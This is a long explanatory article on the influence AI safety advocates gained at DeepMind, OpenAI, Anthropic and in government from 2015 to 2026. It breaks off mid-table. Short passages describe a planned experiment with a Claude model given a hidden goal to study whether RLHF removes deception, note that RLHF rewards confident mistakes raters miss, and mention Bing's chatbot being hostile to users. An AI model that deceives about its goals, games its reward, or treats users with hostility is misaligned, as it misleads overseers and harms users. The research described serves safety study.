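# How much influence AI safety advocates gained, 2015–2026

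## Who AI safety advocates are and how their influence can be measured

AI safety advocates are people who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including a loss of human control over AI systems. Since about 2015, many have tried to reduce the risk by gaining influence over how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. They founded AI companies, joined boards and safety teams, took jobs in government testing bodies, funded think tanks and drafted laws. Trying to reduce the risk by holding such positions is called the influence strategy. People who share these fears disagree about whether it has worked, and some think it has made matters worse.

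Most of the effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary three years later. Nobody can test what a model can do before it exists, so lawmakers often rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which developers can estimate in advance. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 10^26 in 116 days, and several rules apply only above a threshold on this scale. Compute is a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover as the years pass.

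### Who counts as an advocate

"AI safety" has a broad and a narrow meaning. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term for all efforts to prevent and mitigate harm from AI systems, including laws and standards, and reserves "alignment" for the technical problem of making highly capable systems behave compatibly with human values even in the worst case. Neither meaning exactly fits advocates, because the broad one includes an engineer who audits hiring software for bias, and the narrow one excludes a lobbyist who works on a bill about catastrophic risk but has never trained a model.

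The engineer belongs to a different tradition, which focuses mainly on harm that AI systems already do. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Many in this tradition regard talk of extinction as a distraction that also flatters AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. Safety advocates usually answer that people need to work on irreversible harms before they happen. Some people belong to both groups, and the groups sometimes want the same things, such as outside audits. But the distinction matters when measuring influence, because a company's "safety" staff may spend their time on hate speech, and people who fear catastrophe may have had no part in a law with "AI safety" in its title.

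The line is harder to draw within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. An Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you also ought to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income.

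According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), 23 people initially promised to donate 10% of their salary, and almost 11,500 have now made the promise. It originally covered poverty in developing countries. In 2014 it became a promise to improve the lives of others, which let members give to animal welfare or to reducing catastrophic risks from technology. Catastrophic risk is now one of the movement's three main causes, along with global poverty and factory farming. According to The Standard, the movement's interest in AI also owes much to rationalism, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone.

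Effective altruists and people who fear advanced AI overlap only partly as groups. An effective altruist may give only to vaccination programmes, and someone who fears advanced AI may have no involvement in effective altruism.

Much of the dispute over the movement's boundary concerns Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company he founded in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. He insists that he is not a member, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she does not identify with the terminology. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports both denials, along with a memo then circulating in the White House in which a political adviser to President Trump places Dario Amodei at the movement's foundation.

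Amodei's critics can point to several ties between Anthropic and effective altruism (EA). Amodei signed the giving promise in 2010, as a student, and has publicly described giving $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines. Karnofsky, his former roommate and now his brother-in-law, works at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls a car journey that he and Amodei spent discussing which charitable causes do the most good, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A third founder, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist. In early 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give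 away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded and which is also the largest funder of AI safety work.

Infobae reports that the Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the signatories. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people, so 50 would be under one per cent of the staff even if none of them had left. The share is much higher among the founders, three of whom signed out of seven. Amodei can truthfully deny membership while being very close to the movement's centre, and much of the argument consists of one side asserting that closeness and the other denying membership.

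Whether someone is an AI safety advocate depends on the work they do and the reasons they give for it. By that test Amodei clearly qualifies, as does Yudkowsky, who has very different views about what to do. So does Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's sincerity is open to doubt. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, put Anthropic in a network of "AI doomers", according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, while Nvidia, the chip maker, described Amodei's calls for regulation to Fortune (2025) as lobbying for "regulatory capture". These complaints conflict, since the first implies that he believes his warnings too much and the second that he uses them to hobble competitors. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can see what a company does when caution would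 cost it money, which is better evidence than any label.

### The influence strategy and its premises

The strategy assumes that the technology is coming anyway, that insiders can steer it, that they will keep their aims under pressure, and that their presence will not speed up its development. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions has reason to doubt the whole plan.

The belief that AI is coming anyway has a technical basis. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise what people now call scaling laws. Roughly, models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. If progress depends on scale more than on any secret idea, then every group with enough money can make it, and one group's restraint achieves little. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate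 80% Of Our Wealth*, Amodei went further in a January 2026 essay, arguing that the prize is too tempting for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down.

Even a critic who accepts that somebody would build the technology eventually can ask when, and a few years might matter a great deal if safety research needs the time. The premise that somebody would build it anyway is also somewhat circular, because each company that enters the race in response to its rivals gives the next one a reason to enter.

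Anthropic's founders have said that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first, with safety in mind, according to *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025). One argument for this is that some safety research clearly requires access to a capable model and its training process. In 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, was planning a version of its model Claude that would openly aim to answer users helpfully but secretly aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, since naive deception might disappear in training. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*,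 which reports the episode, describes the need to build advanced models in order to lead on safety as Anthropic's paradox. It is less clear whether such research requires a company that competes to build the most capable model.

The other argument is that a company's size in the market gives it influence. Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the direction of the whole industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, and the company's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July. Rivals watch a company that grows this fast, but they may copy only its products and not its safety practices.

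*Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from Amodei's words about the industry. A company that gives up sales for the sake of caution may lose the standing that justified founding it, while one that keeps pace may end up doing what its founders set out to prevent. Anthropic's founders saw this problem and agreed to cede control of the corporate board to a group of experts who would have only a limited financial stake in the company's success. They have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. The promise removes much of the personal motive for greed, but it also means that the causes the founders care about gain whenever the share price rises, and a person can find it easier to excuse a risky release for the sake of charity than for personal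 gain.

Statements of principle are poor evidence on this point. A commenter in the forum thread *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* contrasted Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" of March 2023, which said it might be necessary to halt AI progress, with Amodei's later remark that he was not at all an advocate of a pause. By September 2026 he was arguing for a slowdown. He may have been waiting for the danger to grow, but the three positions are equally consistent with his adjusting his view to circumstances, because a promise to stop "if necessary" has no effect until someone decides that stopping is necessary.

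The remaining premise, that advocates do not speed the technology up, is in tension with the argument from market weight, because the revenue that gets Anthropic a hearing also pays for larger models and gives competitors a reason to hurry. A defender can reply that the acceleration is small because the race was already on, but that reply again relies on the claim that the technology would be developed anyway. The problem mostly disappears in government, since an official who tests models adds no competitor to the market. The doubts there are about whether ministers listen to her and whether the next administration keeps her office.

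### Four steps and three questions

Influence comes in four steps, and an advocate can reach one without reaching the next. People on both sides of these arguments tend to speak of it as one thing that advocates have or lack.

- Holding a position: the advocate has a job, a board seat or a grant budget.
- Having access to a decision: she learns of it in time, sees the evidence and can object.
- Changing the decision: the company or government does something other than what it was going to do.
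- Changing the outcome: events in the world go differently, after everyone else has reacted.

Evidence is easiest to find for positions, harder for access and hardest for changed decisions. A staff list is enough to establish that someone holds a position. Access is recorded in minutes, emails and testimony, most of which stay private. A changed decision can be identified only if somebody recorded the earlier plan. Conference registrations and giving pledges are evidence of what people believe and whom they know, so they don't establish even a position.

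When a change looks like a success, one still has to ask who caused it. Companies like to show that their safety teams matter, and donors want to see results. Opponents exaggerate too, and the adviser who wrote the White House memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Because so many people are inclined to overstate advocates' power or, as at Anthropic, to play down their connections, a dated document is more trustworthy than a recollection.

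Measuring influence also requires estimating what would have happened without the advocates. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the usual substitutes are the plan that existed before the advocate objected, the conduct of similar companies without such a person, and what changed after she left. Replacement complicates all of these comparisons. If an advocate had turned down a job on a safety team, somebody else would have taken it, so her contribution is the difference between what she did and what that person would have done, which may be large or close to nothing. Some influence leaves no trace, because managers who expect an objection may never propose the reckless plan.

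It is hard to tell whether the change lowered risk. Navaie describes alignment as an evidence-of-absence problem, in which researchers must justify, with very high confidence, that an unacceptable failure will not occur, and they cannot provoke a catastrophe to check. One would expect a year without disaster whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder, but the result gives some reason for caution when a laboratory reports that its own safety work succeeded. In practice, one has to use substitute measures such as weeks of delay, tests that somebody actually ran, or safeguards that outsiders tried and failed to break.

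### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new model on 1 March. Its safety team finds that the model gives hackers dangerous help and persuades the chief executive to delay the release by eight weeks to fix it. On 22 March, a rival releases an equally capable product.

The team had a position and access, and it changed the decision. It can truthfully report that it held back a dangerous model for eight weeks. But a rival released a model with the same abilities on 22 March, three weeks after the original release date of 1 March, so the public gained three weeks. Hackers could use the rival's model for the other five. If the delay is *d* weeks and the rival follows *r* weeks after the original date, the public gains the smaller of *d* and *r*.

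This assumes that the rival would have shipped on 22 March anyway. If its managers heard of the delay and rushed their own release out a week early, the gain shrinks to two weeks, and the rival's model may also be less well tested. If the rival was a year behind, the team gained the full eight weeks.

The length of the delay measures only part of its effect. The delayed model comes out on 26 April with the repairs, so its users are safer than they would have been, provided that the repairs work and that customers have not all moved to the rival in the meantime. Much also depends on what people did with the three weeks. Software companies that knew of the danger could have used them to fix their own weaknesses, but if the safety team's finding stayed secret, probably none did. The chief executive has also lost five weeks of sales to a competitor and may be harder to persuade next time.

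## 2010–2018: DeepMind, OpenAI and the first attempts to steer AI from inside

DeepMind is the earliest prominent case in which people who feared advanced AI set out to build it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. When the interviewer asked how likely extinction was soon after human-level AI, Legg said it might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent and that nobody had a good estimate.

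Hassabis talked more about what AGI could do for medicine, energy and the climate, but he looked for investors among people who already took AGI seriously. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the magazine 1843, he spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran and the investor Peter Thiel funded. Thiel then put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. He was not worried about safety in the way Legg was, and had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the technology would arrive too late. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested early. He did fear advanced AI, largely because he had read Yudkowsky's essays.

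### The terms of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson and for more than $500 million according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating, and Hodson reports that he had enough cash not to need a buyer. In a press article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Tallinn says that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the highest and DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he was not privy to the details. If he is right, the founders accepted less money partly in exchange for that promise, which is better evidence of their motives than their statements about safety.

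Journalists and participants have reported four terms:

- Google would set up an ethics and safety board to oversee DeepMind.
- A contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give that board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.
- DeepMind would stay in London and operate as a separate entity.
- Nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, as Hassabis told an interviewer in early 2015.

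Neither company has published the contract. Hodson learned of the Review Agreement from one person familiar with the sale, who believed it gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

Even on this favourable account, the board's control would begin only once AGI existed, so until then it gave the founders no say over what Google did with their research. No published account explains who would have decided when a system counted as AGI. The board also included all three founders, which made it a better check on Google than on DeepMind itself. Google never named the members. By later accounts the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk had invested in DeepMind, but within months of the meeting he was backing a rival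 laboratory.

DeepMind first lost some of its separation from Google in health care. Suleyman had recruited a panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind Health, which handled British patients' records, and had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had already resigned. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and people familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought its members were better off than directors because they were free to speak in public, but they had no power to stop the takeover. DeepMind insisted that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent.

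Meanwhile DeepMind's managers were negotiating with Google for more legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. Hassabis told his staff on a video call, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He also told them that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

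The founders had little bargaining power. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. As Singh notes, independence made no financial sense for an owner that had bought the company and was still paying its bills. Hassabis did have the loyalty of researchers who might otherwise go to Facebook or Apple. That gave him considerable influence while Google wanted to keep them happy, but no legal right. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He ended up with far more power inside Google than he had in 2014, but no visible way to keep AGI out of Google's control.

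### What became of the limit on military use

The ban on military use lasted longest, partly because Google's staff extended it. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the project and published a set of AI principles, promising not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology. The promise covered the whole company, so for a time Google's public policy was in line with DeepMind's private ban.

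In February 2025 Google deleted the promise. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post defending the change, which cited a global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Public evidence doesn't show whether he came to believe that democratic countries needed the technology or lost the argument and defended the result. He still worries about advanced AI. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, reports his call for an American standards body to oversee frontier companies. It also calls the sale of DeepMind a cautionary tale, because Hassabis sold the company on condition that there would be no military use.

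In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argued in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that the phrase "should not be used for" creates no enforceable obligation. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A Google spokesperson called the contract an extension of an existing one and said the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

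Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent this. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says nobody acted on it before Google signed. More than 600 employees then signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to no effect. Turner admits that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, though Transformer separately quotes a DeepMind researcher who remembers managers insisting that Google would not give way.

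It is unclear what a refusal would have achieved, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. On 1 May it named eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner hoped that Anthropic, which had refused similar terms in February, would not have to hold out alone. Two large refusals might have forced the Pentagon to bargain. By October 2026 more researchers had left Google DeepMind or were preparing to leave.

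### Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015, a year after the sale, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people who feared AI at a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had just founded the institute as a charity. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. The meeting led to an open letter, signed by thousands of people, that called for research on how to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. Until then, many academics had treated the subject as science fiction.

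Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later. That July it awarded about $7 million, including about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The grants paid people to work on the problem and gave some of them a career in it. But the total was tiny compared with what the companies were spending, and grants to universities gave nobody a say in how a company trained its models.

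Musk wanted to do more than give research grants. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose founders included Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman. They promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make a financial return, and claimed $1 billion in pledges. Most of that money never came. Musk gave $38 million, and OpenAI says other early donors gave somewhat over $90 million in total. Within two years its leaders had decided that donations could not buy the computers they needed.

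In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made the clearest attempt of these years to buy influence over an AI company. It granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Karnofsky's future brother-in-law Dario Amodei, were advising it and sharing a house with Karnofsky.

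The argument for the grant was that a board seat is hard to get once a company no longer needs the money. The arguments against it were that OpenAI already had donors and safety-minded researchers, so the money may have paid for work that would have gone ahead anyway, and that the grant associated Open Philanthropy with a company racing to build AGI. No public document from 2017 or 2018 identifies a decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky. He left the board in 2021, two years before it dismissed Altman.

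In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and declared that OpenAI's main duty was to humanity. The Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

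OpenAI's promise to step aside and assist a rival was unusual for a company, and it addressed a real danger that companies close to building AGI would skip safety work to get there first. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the rival's values were compatible, whether it was close, and what assistance meant. Two laboratories could each sincerely conclude that the other was careless. OpenAI also stated in the Charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, and that commitment took effect immediately. OpenAI has announced no decision under its promise to step aside.

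### What Musk's lawsuit brought to light

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of having "stolen a charity". *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the trial evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, along with Brockman's personal diaries.

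The early emails are the best evidence that fear of AI helped to start OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as a first-class requirement, under a small governing group that might include Bill Gates and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer. Musk agreed. But Altman was writing to a rich man known to be alarmed about Google, so the emails may show what Altman thought would persuade Musk as much as what he believed.

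By 2017 OpenAI's founders were mostly arguing about control and money. They were planning a for-profit arm, and Musk wanted to run it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms would give him a path to absolute control over AGI, though they had set up OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They risked losing their biggest donor by sending this, so their fear was probably real. But the email also protected their own position, and in his diary that year Brockman was asking himself what would get him to $1 billion.

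Musk's record is mixed too. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known of the for-profit plans since at least 2017 and had registered a company through his family office to serve as a for-profit OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake or folding the laboratory into Tesla, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, as IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts. The founders seem to have sincerely feared what would happen if Google reached AGI alone. Each also thought he was a better person to have it, and no one can separate the safety motive from the rivalry using the documents.

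On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. California law gave him three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, and the jury concluded that he knew of the conduct by 2021. Musk had testified that he waited because he believed Sam Altman's reassurances. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and OpenAI did not have to undo its restructuring or remove Altman. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

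The rest of the case continued without the question of the mission. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, antitrust claims, OpenAI's counterclaims and court-ordered mediation were all still under way as of August 2026, and Musk had not filed his appeal because he was waiting for the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost.

### The levers at the end of 2018

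At the end of 2018, OpenAI's Charter was eight months old, the talks over DeepMind's independence were continuing, and Google had just taken over DeepMind's health division. For each lever, the table gives the furthest of the four steps that public evidence shows it had reached by then.

| Lever | Furthest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Ethics Board | Holding a position | Its control would start only with AGI, and no decision of the board is public |
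| DeepMind's founders as managers | Changing the decision, within their own laboratory | They set the research agenda but could not keep DeepMind Health |
| Grants after Puerto Rico | Holding a position | 37 teams had money, and none had a role in a company's decisions |
| Musk's seat at OpenAI | Lost | He left after failing to get control |
| Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI | Having access | Karnofsky could question and vote, with no known change as a result |
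| OpenAI's Charter | None yet | A promise about a future rival, which only OpenAI could interpret |

The clearest case of people inside a company reversing its decision was the Google petition against Project Maven. Most of the 4,000 who signed it objected to military work and had no particular view about AGI. Google withdrew, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. The one large difference that people who feared AGI had made by then was the creation of OpenAI, a second well-funded laboratory trying to build it.

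## 2019–2022: Anthropic and the charge that safety researchers sped up AI

In 2019 several of the OpenAI staff who feared advanced AI were also building the company's largest models. Dario Amodei led the team behind GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and then pushed for a far larger successor, GPT-3. He and some colleagues left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Some people in the AI safety movement accuse them of doing more to speed AI up than to make it safe. The argument is mostly about what other companies would have done without them.

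### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

Amodei came to language models through alignment research. In 2017 he managed Paul Christiano, who was looking for a way to teach a program a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Christiano considered testing his method with simulated judgements first, but Amodei persuaded him to start with real people. In one demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from human feedback. Across the published experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment.

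Amodei wanted a model good enough at language to discuss human values, since researchers could learn little about them from training a model to do a backflip. He and Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model as too dangerous, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. According to the critical newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the policy team under Jack Clark, a future Anthropic founder, made that decision, while Amodei's team built the model. OpenAI had already published enough about its methods for outsiders to try to train their own versions.

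If GPT-2 was risky, a larger model would be riskier, and the journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei saw this as a reason to go faster. He wanted OpenAI to scale up as quickly as possible and withhold the results, so that it would have a long lead in which to make the models safe. He proposed using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps, but Altman, Sutskever and Brockman all supported him. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

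In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, published their scaling laws with other colleagues. Any company could now estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. That June OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, sooner than Amodei had intended, and he reportedly felt that Altman had misled him. His group had persuaded OpenAI to build the model, but the plan also required control over its release, which the group did not have.

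### How RLHF works and how it reached ChatGPT

GPT-3 wrote fluently but was a poor assistant, because it had learned only to continue text. If a user typed a question, it might continue with more questions of the same kind. OpenAI fixed this mainly with Christiano's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its usual form has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
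2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is 73 per cent.
4. The language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

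In the last step, engineers usually reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the one they started with. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

The method takes little human labor because a modest number of human rankings trains a reward model that can then score millions of answers. But it rewards whatever the raters like, including confident mistakes they fail to notice. Christiano knew this, and he saw RLHF as groundwork for harder methods in which AI systems would help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone.

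Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over after Irving left for DeepMind, and refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe then led the work to put it into products. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

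Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023, and commenters argued at length about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good sample conversations would have done nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good models had become. One commenter replied that RLHF had solved the worst problem of earlier chatbots, which was that they said offensive things.

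Comparing OpenAI's models provides a partial test. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that people had rated highly. It trained the next version with full RLHF and released it days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the improvement was modest, while a commenter who had tried the earlier version found ChatGPT much better at conversation. However, the two models may also have learned from different data.

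In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and it was sometimes hostile to users. The commenter took this as proof that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. RLHF probably mattered most because it made chatbots polite enough for a large company to offer to everyone.

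### Leaving OpenAI

The group that left OpenAI disliked its approach to safety, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Hao reports that several of them, including Amodei, also complained to individual board members that Altman had already decided on the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's release while letting dissenters believe they had a say. She concludes that Amodei also wanted more control over AI development himself.

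They hurried because their own research implied that, if models kept improving with scale, the cost of building a leading one would keep rising and a new company would soon be unable to catch up. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock".

Much of Anthropic's first money came from people who shared its founders' fears about AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led a $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led a $580 million round in April 2022, when Anthropic had around 40 staff and no product. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. FTX's creditors benefited from the investment. FTX held roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic,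 and its estate sold shares in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Anthropic said it would spend the 2022 money on infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models, which its founders considered necessary for safety research. Ordinary investors might have backed seven well-known researchers anyway, but people worried about AI backed them first. The movement therefore bears more responsibility for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

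### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. Rajiv Singh describes in *Anthropic* (2026) how the company's staff, then about 50 people, argued on Slack that summer about whether to release it. Some feared that a successful launch would make other laboratories rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back, and Anthropic used it for safety research. He later told a reporter, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race to release chatbots began anyway. Anthropic introduced Claude in March 2023, after a few partners had tested it for months.

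Anthropic's delay of Claude is the clearest case from these years of safety advocates changing a commercial decision to their own disadvantage. If Claude could have come out in July or August 2022, Anthropic delayed it by seven or eight months. ChatGPT came out after four or five months, so the delay postponed the start of the race by at most that long.

The gain from Anthropic's restraint may have been smaller. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's executives hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped hasten the kind of release it had held Claude back to delay. Almost nobody outside the industry knew that Claude existed, so governments and other companies couldn't use the extra months to prepare, and rivals had no example to follow.

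### The acceleration charge

Critics call Amodei's circle "moderate accelerationists", meaning that it chose courses of action that sped AI up and justified them as safety work. Their case has five premises:

- The group did much of the work that made scaling succeed.
- Other companies would have taken much longer to do it.
- RLHF turned the resulting models into something companies could sell.
- The lost time was worth more than the safety research that came out of the work.
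- Founding Anthropic made matters worse by adding another competitor.

The main papers' author lists confirm the first premise. Four future founders of Anthropic co-wrote the scaling laws paper, and Brown was first author of the GPT-3 paper.

Defenders mostly attack the second premise, and the release dates of large language models give them some support.

| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters (billions) |
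|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 0.34 |
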